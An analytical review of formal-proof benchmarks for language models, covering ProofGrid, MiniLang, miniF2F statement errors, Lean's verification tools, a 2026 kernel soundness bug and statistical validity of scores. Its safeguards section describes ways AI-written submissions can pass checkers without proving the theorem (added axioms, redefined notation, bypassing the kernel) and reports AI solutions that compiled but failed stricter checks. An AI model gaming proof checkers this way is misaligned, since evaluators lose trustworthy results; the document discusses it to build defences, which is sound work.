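Most of the headline rise from 40.2% to 69.1% came from the prover, which raised Isar's score by almost 24 points without any change of language. The smaller language scored about five points higher than Isar when both had the prover and about five points lower when neither did. The other model showed the same pattern.

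Xu and colleagues attribute the loss to how the two languages close goals. One Isar command can finish all the remaining goals together, but in MiniLang the model has to finish them one at a time and so keep count. When both languages had the prover, only about one of the five points gained came from fewer syntax errors. The rest came from fewer failed proof steps, so the simpler language seems to have improved the proofs themselves.

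MiniLang partly answers Arkoudas and Batzoglou. It reduces what a model has to know about the language, but it hides even more of the logic inside single commands. The improved prover proved nearly 43% of the archive's theorems with a single `END`.

The models in this experiment also learned from about 285,000 translated proofs. A later system by some of the same researchers, described in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), used general models without such training. The models write MiniLang steps in JSON, a data format they already use to call tools, and the system returns the remaining goals after each edit. Claude Opus 4.5, which predates the public release of the MiniLang proofs in December 2025, solved 72 of 73 miniF2F problems with this system. GPT-6 Sol solved the whole benchmark at an average cost of $0.17 per problem.

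A model can write proofs in a language without having seen thousands of examples, at least if the language is small and the checker gives feedback. But the system still relied on other kinds of exposure, since the models were very familiar with JSON and miniF2F's problems come from well-known competitions.

### Whether NDL avoids the problem

NDL also has familiar features, including programming-style punctuation and a style of reasoning that Arkoudas and Batzoglou describe as common in mathematics and logic textbooks. A model trained on more logic textbooks probably has an advantage, even if its training data included no NDL.

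Familiarity with other languages can also lower a model's score. Widely used programming languages such as C and Python group a chain of `&` symbols to the left, unlike NDL. That may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro grouped the formula wrongly in the proof discussed earlier. If so, strict accuracy on ProofGrid partly measures whether a model can follow NDL's grouping rule instead of a more familiar one.

Designers can disguise a language to reduce such effects, as the study of program equivalence did with its two invented programming languages. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, did something similar in Lean with 68 theorems from the Natural Number Game, a set of exercises that builds up arithmetic from a few axioms. Each prompt contained all the definitions and earlier theorems the proof could use, and allowed only basic tactics.

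Li then replaced letters in the names of definitions, operations and theorems with random characters, at five levels ranging from about 2% of the characters to all of them. At the highest level, the name for addition is a meaningless string, but the axioms still determine how the operation behaves. Five models tried to prove each theorem five times at every level, without feedback.

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved significantly fewer theorems when the names were scrambled. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did not, though all five models took longer to answer. Li concludes that the three reasoning models kept the same accuracy, but a small drop is quite possible for GPT-5. If scrambling had no effect on it, differences as large as those observed would occur only about 9% of the time.

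The scrambling also left Lean's syntax and tactics unchanged, so it tests how much models depend on familiar mathematical names but not how much they depend on knowing Lean. Models could still have recognised the structure of arithmetic, although Li found no answer in which a model explicitly identified it.

### The same theorems in several languages

A better test would give the same models the same theorems in several languages. None of the studies so far quite does this. Xu, Li and colleagues compared their MiniLang system with Amazon's agent for Isar, using Claude Opus 4.8 in both. Their system solved all 73 miniF2F problems in the sample and Amazon's solved 65. But the systems also edit proofs in different ways, and Xu and colleagues point out that the effects of the language and the editing method are hard to separate because models already know Isar and don't know MiniLang.

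ProofGrid's problems would be a good starting point because they require no mathematics and are easy to state in Lean. Each comparison below changes mainly one factor.

| Compare scores in | To estimate the effect of |
|---|---|
| NDL and NDL with scrambled keywords and symbols | Familiarity with the notation |
| NDL and Lean with only basic tactics | Lean's syntax and rules |
| Lean with basic tactics and Lean with all tactics | Automation |

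Testers could estimate how much familiar mathematics helps by stating a second set of theorems, taken from ordinary mathematics, in Lean with both normal and scrambled names. They would have to keep the number of attempts, the feedback and the token limit the same throughout. They would also need both strict and corrected scores, because a model has more chances to slip in a proof that takes 20 lines in NDL than in the same proof in three lines of Lean.

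If Arkoudas and Batzoglou's objection is right, models with little Lean training will do much worse in basic Lean than in NDL, and the ranking of models will change between the two. If the ranking stays the same in every language, including the scrambled one, then knowledge of the language explains little of the difference between models, and Lean benchmarks test reasoning better than they suggest.

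The PL1 problems would probably be too easy for this comparison. The strongest models already get nearly all of them right in NDL, so they would probably score close to 100% in several of the languages. In Lean with all tactics, `tauto` might solve many of them by itself. The harder pigeonhole and graph problems would leave more room for scores to differ, but only if the model has to write out the logic in every language, without a solver to fill in the steps.

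## Whether an accepted proof proves the right thing

Comparing scores across languages makes sense only if an accepted proof proves the intended theorem. A buggy checker may accept an invalid proof. The formal statement may not match the problem it is supposed to express. A submission may also break the rules, for example by adding an axiom, and get credit for a theorem it doesn't prove.

A second checker can expose a bug in the first, but it can't detect a statement that differs from the intended one, because both check the same statement. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can confirm that a statement has a proof but not that the statement is the one its author intended.

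### Statements that mean something else

Suppose a designer wants a model to prove that for every number n there is a prime larger than n, but types one wrong symbol.

```
-- intended
example (n : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ n < p := sorry

-- mistranslated
example (n : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime → n < p :=
  ⟨n + 1, fun _ => by omega⟩
```

The mistranslated version replaces the "and" of the intended version with "implies", so it needs only a number p that is larger than n if p is prime. The proof sets p to n + 1, does not use the condition that p is prime, and calls `omega`, a tactic for whole-number arithmetic, to confirm that n < n + 1. The intended theorem needs a real argument, such as Euclid's. Any sound checker will accept the trivial proof, because the mistranslated statement is true.

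In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. His version required the sum of the two primes minus the target to equal zero. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it replaces any negative result with zero, so 6 − 20 counts as 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the statement for every even target from 6 up. All six kernel checks accepted the proof. In exact arithmetic, the pair was wrong for 999,997 of the 999,998 targets he tested.

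The same thing happens by accident. In February 2026 a user in the Lean community's chat asked for feedback on a Lean project. The project compiled and relied only on standard axioms, but another user unfolded the definitions in the main theorem and found that the theorem stated only that the set of the first ten primes equals itself.

Other mistakes make a statement impossible to prove. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement fails when a, b and c are all 0. On a benchmark, this kind of error makes models look weaker, which is the opposite effect of the error about primes.

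### Four tests for AI-written Lean code

Buzzard's post, from November 2026, is a response to OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers the month before, many of them with Lean code. He proposes four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes them all, and in short they are:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
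2. Does the code compile?
3. Is that statement what the code proves?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

About 290 of the OpenAI theorems came with Lean code, and in around 38 cases (13%) the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results, and Buzzard's impression is that it published some formalizations before they were finished. Still, a reader who saw "with Lean code" beside a title could easily have assumed that the code covered the main theorem.

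An expert can usually answer question 1 by reading a few lines, but not if the statement depends on definitions that Mathlib lacks. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully.

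He thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is good evidence against a definition that wrongly leaves a group off the list, because the theorem would then have been false and the proof would have failed. The proof is weaker evidence against a definition that accidentally covers too many groups, since that would make the theorem easier to prove.

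Question 2 can be hard to answer for a very long proof. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and when Buzzard tried to compile it, his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

Buzzard has no reason to think that the OpenAI code will fail the remaining tests. His complaint is that nobody has run them systematically.

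### Errors in benchmark statements

The benchmarks' own statements have the same problem. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared all 488 miniF2F problems with their Lean versions and corrected more than 300 of the Lean statements. Sixteen, including 13 in the test set, were impossible to prove because of errors such as a missing bracket or the wrong Mathlib function. Another 169 were easier than the English problem. Some left out part of the question, added a helpful assumption, or covered only non-negative numbers when the problem was about all real numbers.

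The researchers released two corrected versions. In the simpler one, the English and Lean statements match, but a problem that asks for an answer may still give that answer in its statement. The competition version restores the original contest questions, so the model has to find the answer or pick it from the multiple-choice options before proving it. They gave five provers 32 attempts at each test problem.

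| Prover | Original | Corrected, simpler | Corrected, competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 50.0% | 41.0% | 38.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2% | 48.4% | 46.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Goedel-V2 | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% |

The errors had inflated every prover's score by 5 to 12 points but had not changed the ranking.

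Ospanov and colleagues attribute the drop to the simplified problems, which became harder once corrected. That explains most of the loss for four of the provers but not for Goedel-V2, which solved about 19 fewer test problems in the simpler corrected version. It no longer solved ten of the simplified problems but newly solved eight that had been unprovable, a net loss of two. The rest of the drop, about 17 problems, must come from the other rewritten statements or from chance.

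The 13 unprovable statements also limit scores on the original test set to about 95%, so Leanstral's 100% in July 2026 must come from a version with at least those statements repaired.

The effect was larger in a test of the whole process, in which one model translates the English problem into Lean and another proves the translated statement. With the best pair of models, Lean accepted a proof for 77.5% of the original test problems. When human experts gave no credit for proofs of greatly simplified statements, the figure fell to 49.2%. By the same standard, the figure was 69.7% on the simpler corrected version.

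Experts make these errors even when they work carefully. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that specialists wrote and reviewed by hand. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in 11 of them. In seven other cases, the published theorem was false because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, so an exact translation would have been unprovable. The researchers fixed the problems before releasing the statements. The Formal Conjectures collection had merged 511 corrections of wrongly translated statements by October 2026.

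It isn't always clear what counts as an error. *Fyan* (2026) reports a second review of 300 formal statements already labeled for whether they matched their English versions. The reviewers changed 56 labels. They allowed the two versions to differ only in ways a reader sees at a glance, so some of the changes probably reflect this strict criterion rather than mistakes by the first reviewers.

Proving a benchmark's statements is a useful way to check them, and Ospanov and colleagues supply a proof for every corrected problem. A proof rules out an unprovable statement but not one that is too easy. An unexpectedly short proof can reveal that a statement is too easy, as the maintainers of Formal Conjectures have found, but only if somebody then compares the statement with the original problem.

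### Safeguards against invalid submissions

Even when the statement is correct, a submission may compile without proving it. The Lean Language Reference groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious code and describes a series of increasingly strict checks.

In ordinary use, Lean's editor puts a blue double tick beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. But the tick also appears if the proof uses an earlier lemma whose own proof is only `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` detects this by listing every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other results. Any `sorry` appears in the list as the axiom `sorryAx`, along with any axioms the author added. An ordinary proof should depend on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

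This list can't reveal every trick, because Lean code can do almost anything while it compiles. For example, it could store a theorem without sending it to the kernel. A program called lean4checker therefore runs the stored proofs through the kernel again.

A submission could also change a definition or notation so that the theorem looks the same but states something easier to prove. To prevent this, the tester writes the statement in a challenge file that the model can't edit. A tool called comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, and exports the proof. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the exported theorem is identical to the one in the challenge file and has the kernel check the proof again. An independent checker can then do the same check. The tester lists the theorems and permitted axioms in a settings file, as Reservoir, Lean's package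 index, shows.

The Lean project's leaderboard, lean-eval, accepts only solutions that pass comparator. In December 2025, a user of the Lean community's chat reported AI-written solutions that compiled without `sorry` but failed a stricter check by SafeVerify, which compares a solution with the original problem file. Not all such failures are attempts to cheat. Another message in the discussion suggested that checking tools may reject correct proofs over trivial differences between files.

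None of these safeguards can verify that the challenge file contains the right theorem. If the file contained the mistranslated statement about primes, the one-line proof would pass every check.

### The false proof that Lean's kernel accepted

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry` and passed Lean's kernel, but it was invalid.

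Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains the cause in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean users can define new types of object in terms of existing ones, such as a tree that stores its branches in a list. To process such a definition, the kernel builds a simplified helper type. If the existing type had a parameter that none of its contents used, the helper type left the parameter out, and the kernel never checked it. An author could use a meaningless expression as that parameter and derive `False`, Lean's contradiction, from it. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the kernel would have accepted a proof of any statement.

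Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because an earlier stage of Lean checks such expressions. The author had to bypass that stage with a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's code to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Within an hour, Lean's developers had a fix that made the kernel check the missing parameters. A later change also made the kernel check that these parameters behave as parameters should.

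The independent checker nanoda also accepted the false proof. It didn't have this bug, but the version in use was a week old and had an unrelated one, and the proof exploited both. This bug also worked through comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, takes this as evidence against relying on second checkers. Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, knew of no case where a second checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He recommends smaller kernels. Isabelle builds its complicated definitions from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel, so a mistake in that code can't produce a contradiction. He admits that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs, though he says far fewer than some other systems.

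His case for small kernels is strong, but second checkers have a better record than he suggests. Two days after his post, de Moura reported that OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find several more mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. But Lean's release notes describe another kernel bug that allowed a false proof, which nanoda also accepted. A second checker lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because two programs can share a mistake, or one proof can exploit a different mistake in each.

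Lean's developers have since added more checkers and begun to prove them correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes four extra kernels and a command that runs them all. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, as long as the set theory the proof uses to model Lean's logic is consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof, supervised by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The official kernel checked the proof. A bug in the compiler could still affect con-leche, so there is also a version in Rust.

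For benchmarks, kernel bugs are a smaller worry than wrong statements. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. Wrong statements affected more than a third of miniF2F. A kernel bug would do the most harm on an open conjecture, where an invalid proof could lead people to believe a false statement. In a benchmark that contains only known theorems, the bug would just give a model unearned credit.

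### Small checkers

There is far less room for error in a language like NDL. Each of its 24 rules takes a few formulas and yields another, so a tester can verify a rule by listing every combination of true and false. For the rule `cases`, which derives C from "A or B", "A implies C" and "B implies C", there are only eight combinations. A SAT solver can also verify each step of an accepted proof, providing a second check that takes little compute.

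A small checker has few users to find its faults, and rules about "every" and "some" are harder to get right than rules about "and" and "or". Arkoudas and Batzoglou found a mistake in the published rules of FLD, which generates English problems from random formulas. Its rule for existential statements, which assert that something exists, lacks a necessary condition.

To use the premise "someone is a thief", a proof temporarily gives that person a name and reasons about them. The name has to be new. It can't already appear in the premises or in another open assumption, and the conclusion can't mention it. Without this condition, the following proof would be legal:

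```
1.  Someone is a thief       premise
2.  Ann is not a thief       premise
3.  |  Ann is a thief        assumption: "Ann" names the thief
4.  |  contradiction         lines 2 and 3
5.  contradiction            existential rule, lines 1 and 3–4
```

Both premises are true if Bob is the thief, yet the proof derives a contradiction from them, and any statement would follow from that contradiction. With the condition, line 3 has to use a new name, as in "K is a thief". That doesn't conflict with line 2, because K may be Bob. The mistake is in the published rule, and FLD's code may still apply the condition. If it doesn't, some of the stored proofs and answers could be wrong.

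Mistranslation is less of a risk in ProofGrid's basic tasks, because the problems are written as formulas and have no English original to match. The pigeonhole and circuit problems could still express an idea incorrectly in formulas. If a formula were missing, the goal might not follow, and a solver could detect that before release. If a formula were too strong, the goal would still follow, perhaps with a much shorter proof, and the solver would not detect the error. FLD translates in the other direction, from formulas into English. If a sentence has two readings, a model may choose the one that doesn't match the original formula and lose the point.

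Small languages also need rules about what a submission may contain. The grader should supply the premises so that a model can't add one that makes the goal trivial. A valid proof can also skip the intermediate reasoning. In NDL0, models cited every premise in a single step until the designers capped each step at five formulas. A second checker would also have accepted those proofs, because they were valid.

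## Whether scores say anything about reasoning in general

A checker can confirm that a model's proof about A, B and C is valid, but not that the model would reason well about a contract or a medical diagnosis. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures the ability its designers have in mind. Arkoudas and Batzoglou think ProofGrid has it. They call symbolic problems "much better gauges of pure reasoning competence" than problems that let a model draw on what it has memorized.

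Several kinds of evidence could support the claim that ProofGrid scores reflect reasoning in general. If they do, models that score well should also do well on other tests of reasoning, and a model's judgments about proofs should be consistent with the proofs it writes. The scores should also predict how models perform on unfamiliar tasks, and training a model to write proofs should make it better at other kinds of reasoning.

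### Comparisons of a few models

Arkoudas and Batzoglou most stress the contrast between o4-mini's 99.5% on the AIME and its 6% on the PL3 writing task. They add that o4-mini scored about 22% on a competition set from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems with short answers, while teams of human mathematicians averaged about 19% on the same set. In their view, the low ProofGrid score fits the experience of users who find that impressive benchmark results don't carry over to real work. This is an impression, since they did not measure how well o4-mini does real work.

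The o4-mini model also does better on some ProofGrid tasks than the paper's summary suggests. ProofGrid reports that o4-mini consistently ranks in the bottom half of the 24 models and well below DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek 3.1. But on the PL1 checking task it ranks 11th with 79%, ahead of R1 at 73% and DeepSeek 3.1 at 45%. On PL1 writing it beats DeepSeek 3.1 by 57% to 49%.

Their other comparison is between GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose scores are close together on MATH 500 and far apart on PL1 writing. The wider spread doesn't mean that the tests measure different things. GPT-4.1 comes last on both, and the other two swap places but are only half a point apart on MATH 500. Even if both tests had ranked the three models in the same order, that would prove little, since it would happen by chance one time in six.

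To find out whether two tests agree, a researcher needs to correlate their scores across many models, preferably ones chosen before anyone has seen the scores. A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Even with 24 models, if the measured correlation between ProofGrid and another test were 0.5, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.75.

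### What factor analyses have found

Factor analysis is a way to look for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why many models' scores on many benchmarks rise and fall together. If one factor explains most of the pattern, a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the rest.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 6, 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. Across the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result for 156 models on ten benchmarks, with one factor explaining 75% of the variance. Both studies took their scores from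 the company Artificial Analysis, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

The number of factors found in models' scores depends partly on the method. Zhu cites Maimon and colleagues, who found eight factors in 60 models' scores on 44 benchmarks, and Burnell and colleagues, who found three in 29 models' scores on 27 tasks. The largest of Burnell's three, comprehension, explained only 33% of the shared variation, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

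A dominant factor also may not be reasoning ability. Benchmark scores may rise together because newer models are better at nearly everything. In Zhu's data, release date explains about half of the variation in the main factor. After Zhu removed the trend over time from each benchmark, that factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, to about 60%. So among models of similar age, scores on different benchmarks still largely rise and fall together.

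Zhu then took the four of the twelve benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use, and predicted the scores on each from the other eleven. The usual statistical test had found only one factor worth keeping, but with linear prediction methods, three factors predicted the scores slightly better than one. The squared error fell by 0.037, on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. With methods based on decision trees, one factor did better. A single general score therefore captures most of what these benchmarks share, but probably not all of it.

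Epoch AI nevertheless publishes such a score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which gives each model a single ability score and uses it to predict the model's results on many benchmarks. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. The ranking seems fairly robust. *Messier* (2026) describes a similar statistical model fitted to a separate collection of test results, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.84 for the 74 language models in both.

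*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that one number can't describe a model fully. A related analysis of almost the same data found a second component, which its author called "Claudiness". It reflects strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models. The index is also hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts it with measures of how long a task a model can complete, which have a meaning outside the benchmarks.

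Formal proof tests rarely appear in this work. Zhu describes benchmarks of professional work, academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and instruction following, but none of formal proof. Epoch AI republishes ProofBench results but doesn't state on its page about the benchmark whether they count toward the index.

If someone added ProofGrid to such an analysis, its scores would probably correlate strongly with the main factor, because nearly all benchmarks do and because newer models also do better on ProofGrid. That correlation alone would be weak evidence that ProofGrid measures reasoning. A more useful analysis would follow Zhu's second test by removing the trend over time, then testing whether adding ProofGrid scores to a general index improves predictions of scores on a benchmark outside mathematics.

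### How far apart the scores are

Arkoudas and Batzoglou put more weight on ProofGrid's power to separate models. They measure it with a discriminability index, the average gap between two models' scores:

DI = (sum of |Aᵢ − Aⱼ| over all pairs of models) ÷ (number of pairs)

Here Aᵢ is the accuracy of model i, between 0 and 1. The index is 0.27 for the PL1 checking task, so two models picked at random differ in accuracy by 27 percentage points on average.

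They describe the index as running from 0 to 1, but with 24 models its maximum is about 0.52. The average gap is largest when half the models score 0 and the other half score 1. Of the 276 pairs, the 144 with one model from each half then differ by 1, and the rest don't differ, which gives an average of 144/276. The index of 0.27 is therefore roughly half its maximum.

A test with the maximum index value would be a bad one, because it would split the models into two groups and show no differences within either. Scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 are a better standard, and they give an index of 0.36 for 24 models. PL1 writing comes close, at 0.34.

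The index depends heavily on which models are in the sample. It is only about 0.05 for the ten best models on PL1 checking, which is the border of strong saturation on Arkoudas and Batzoglou's scale. The 0.27 comes mostly from gaps between strong models and much weaker ones.

A large spread in scores also doesn't show what a test measures. Claude Opus 4, for example, lost most of its gap-filling points because it returned answers in the wrong format, and those errors widened the spread as much as logical errors would have.

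### Two kinds of saturation

Arkoudas and Batzoglou distinguish ceiling saturation, in which the best two or three models score about 95% or more, from discriminative saturation, in which most models score above 90%. They argue that only the second makes a benchmark obsolete. When only a few models score near the top, the benchmark can still be used to rank the others.

By this standard, ProofBench has ceiling saturation, since three Claude models have perfect scores, but it can still distinguish between weaker models. This makes it useful for tracking the whole field but not for choosing between the leading models, which are usually the ones people most want to compare.

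Individual problems can also be saturated. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts a problem as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solve it, and estimates each model's ability only from the other problems. Part of a benchmark can then remain informative after overall scores have reached the maximum.

### Item response theory

An average score gives every problem the same weight. *Position* (2025) points out that this treats all problems as equally informative, although a problem that every model solves can't help to rank them. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, drops that assumption. In the version that Arkoudas and Batzoglou use, the chance that a model solves a problem is

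P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the problem's difficulty and a is how sharply the problem separates models around that difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If its ability is one unit higher, its chance is 73% when a is 1 and 95% when a is 3. A computer program estimates all the abilities, difficulties and sharpness values together from the table of right and wrong answers.

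A problem is most informative about models whose ability is close to its difficulty. Arkoudas and Batzoglou add up the information a task's problems provide over a range of abilities, then divide by the total the task would provide if every problem's difficulty were at the midpoint of that range. The result, between 0 and 1, measures how well a task suits models of a given level.

| Task | Models | Range of θ | Score |
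|---|---|---|---|
| PL1 masking | Lower half | −2 to 0.2 | 0.63 |
| PL3 checking | Weakest | −1.9 to −0.6 | 0.21 |
| PL3 checking | Middle | −0.7 to 0.7 | 0.93 |
| PL3 writing, Tseitin problems | Strongest | 0.9 to 3.1 | 0.85 |
| PL4 writing | Strongest | 0.5 to 3.2 | 0.70 |

The tasks are thus useful for comparing models at different levels of ability. PL3 checking separates mid-ranked models very well but the weakest models poorly. The Tseitin problems, which require a counting argument, separate the best models well, but 13 of the 24 models share the lowest ability estimate on them.

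The method ranks models only slightly differently than plain accuracy does. On PL1 masking, the only change is that it breaks one tie. On PL3 checking, GPT-5 moves just ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 3 Pro just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Arkoudas and Batzoglou attribute these changes to which problems each model solved.

The estimates are also imprecise. An exam normally has far more students than questions, but PL1 masking has 300 problems and only 24 models, so the program has to estimate two properties of each problem from 24 right or wrong answers. Arkoudas and Batzoglou reduce the effect of noise by pulling extreme estimates toward typical values, but they acknowledge that this doesn't eliminate it.

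These results can't show that one ability underlies all of ProofGrid. The formula assumes a single ability, and the researchers fitted it separately to each task or problem family. Each time, they also rescaled the abilities to have an average of zero and the same spread, so the values can't be compared across tasks. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's ability is 2.14 on PL1 masking and 3.27 on PL4 writing, even though it solves far fewer of the PL4 problems. A stronger test would fit one statistical model to all the tasks together and check whether a single ability explains the results as well as several would.

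### Whether the tasks agree with one another

The published accuracies allow a simpler check. If the same ability drives performance on different tasks, the models should rank in a similar order. These are the rank correlations between PL1 writing and three other tasks, over all 24 models:

| Task | Rank correlation with PL1 writing |
|---|---|
| PL1 checking | 0.93 |
| PL4 writing | 0.91 |
| PL3 checking | 0.86 |

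The correlations between scores on ProofGrid's tasks are high, and they are the best evidence that the tasks have something in common. But the sample runs from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and scores on any tests where newer models do better would correlate to some extent. Among the ten best models on PL1 writing, the correlation between PL1 and PL4 writing drops to about 0.5. Scores also diverge on the challenge tasks with very long proofs, where Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score for checking but restored only 6% of the masked proofs.

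PL4 is a revealing comparison because it uses similar problems with different rules. Most of its 200 problems come from the same random source as the PL1 problems, and they are shorter on average. The model has to prove them in a Hilbert system with a third axiom for "not". Like the system Xia and colleagues used, it doesn't allow temporary assumptions. Both columns give accuracy after the checker has repaired small errors.

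| Model | PL1, natural deduction | PL4, Hilbert system |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 71% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 39% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 14% |
| o3 | 80% | 12% |

On 50 longer problems of the same kind, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved six, GPT-5.2 solved three and Gemini 3 Pro solved one. The other five models tested solved none.

Models with low scores may still be able to follow the logic. Hilbert proofs are harder for people too. The deduction theorem guarantees that a proof that uses a temporary assumption can be converted into a Hilbert proof that doesn't, and its proof gives a step-by-step method for doing so. But the method turns each line under the assumption into about three lines, so two nested assumptions can make part of a proof about nine times as long. Some failures were also refusals or breakdowns rather than wrong proofs. For 102 of the 200 problems,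 o3 returned no proof.

Four models with nearly identical scores in natural deduction range from 14% to 71% on easier problems with different rules. A model's score in one small proof language is therefore a poor guide to its score in another, at least among strong models. If the skill transfers this unevenly between two ways of writing the same logic, we can't assume that it transfers to law or medicine.

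### Steps that a model rejects in its own proofs

A model that writes "C follows from A and B" in a proof should also answer yes when asked separately whether C follows from A and B. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested this on the PL3 writing task, where every step has this form. For each step in each model's 300 proofs, they asked the same model whether the conclusion follows from the cited formulas.

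To summarise the results, they define an Epistemic Stability Index. Let r be the share of a model's proofs that contain at least one step the model rejects when it sees that step alone. Then

ESI = 1 − log(1 + 5r) / log 6

The index is 1 if no proof contains a rejected step and 0 if every proof does. If 60 of the 300 proofs contain one, the proportion r is 0.2, and the index is 1 − log(1 + 5r) / log 6 = 1 − log 2 / log 6 ≈ 0.61. Using 1 − r would give 0.80. The researchers chose the logarithm so that even a few proofs with rejected steps would lower the score noticeably. The 5 is their default and sets how strong this effect is.

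They then interpret the index as the probability that a randomly chosen proof agrees with the model's separate judgments. This is wrong because the formula for the index contains a logarithm. From GPT-5.2's index of 0.62, they conclude that nearly 40% of its proofs contradict its own judgments, but solving the formula for r gives about 20%. The last column below shows the results of the same calculation for all nine models.

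| Model | ESI | Proofs with a step the model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.62 | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.61 | 20% |
| o3 | 0.53 | 26% |
| Grok-4 | 0.52 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.48 | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.41 | 38% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.38 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.27 | 54% |

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also write that a model with an index below 0.5 contradicts itself in most of its proofs, which would be true of five of the nine models. The correct threshold is 0.30, and only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fall below it.

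The contradictions are still common and are concentrated in proofs that fail. For incorrect proofs, the researchers report an index of 0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.38 for GPT-5.2, which means that about 73% of Gemini's failed proofs and 41% of GPT-5.2's contain a step that the model itself would reject. The figures are consistent, since Gemini failed on about 84 of the 300 problems and 73% of 84 is 61, which is also about 20% of 300.

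Gemini 3.1 Pro can usually recognise a bad step in its own faulty proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that models can often judge a single inference but fail to use that ability while writing a long proof. They see this as both a fault and an advantage, since a model that can recognise its mistakes could correct them if prompted to check its work, whereas a model with perfectly stable mistakes could not.

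This is evidence that ProofGrid doesn't measure a single ability that a model applies equally well everywhere. But people also find errors when they reread their own drafts. Arkoudas and Batzoglou believe that people's errors, apart from trivial slips, usually reflect stable beliefs. Without results from people on the same task, it's hard to know whether the models are unusual.

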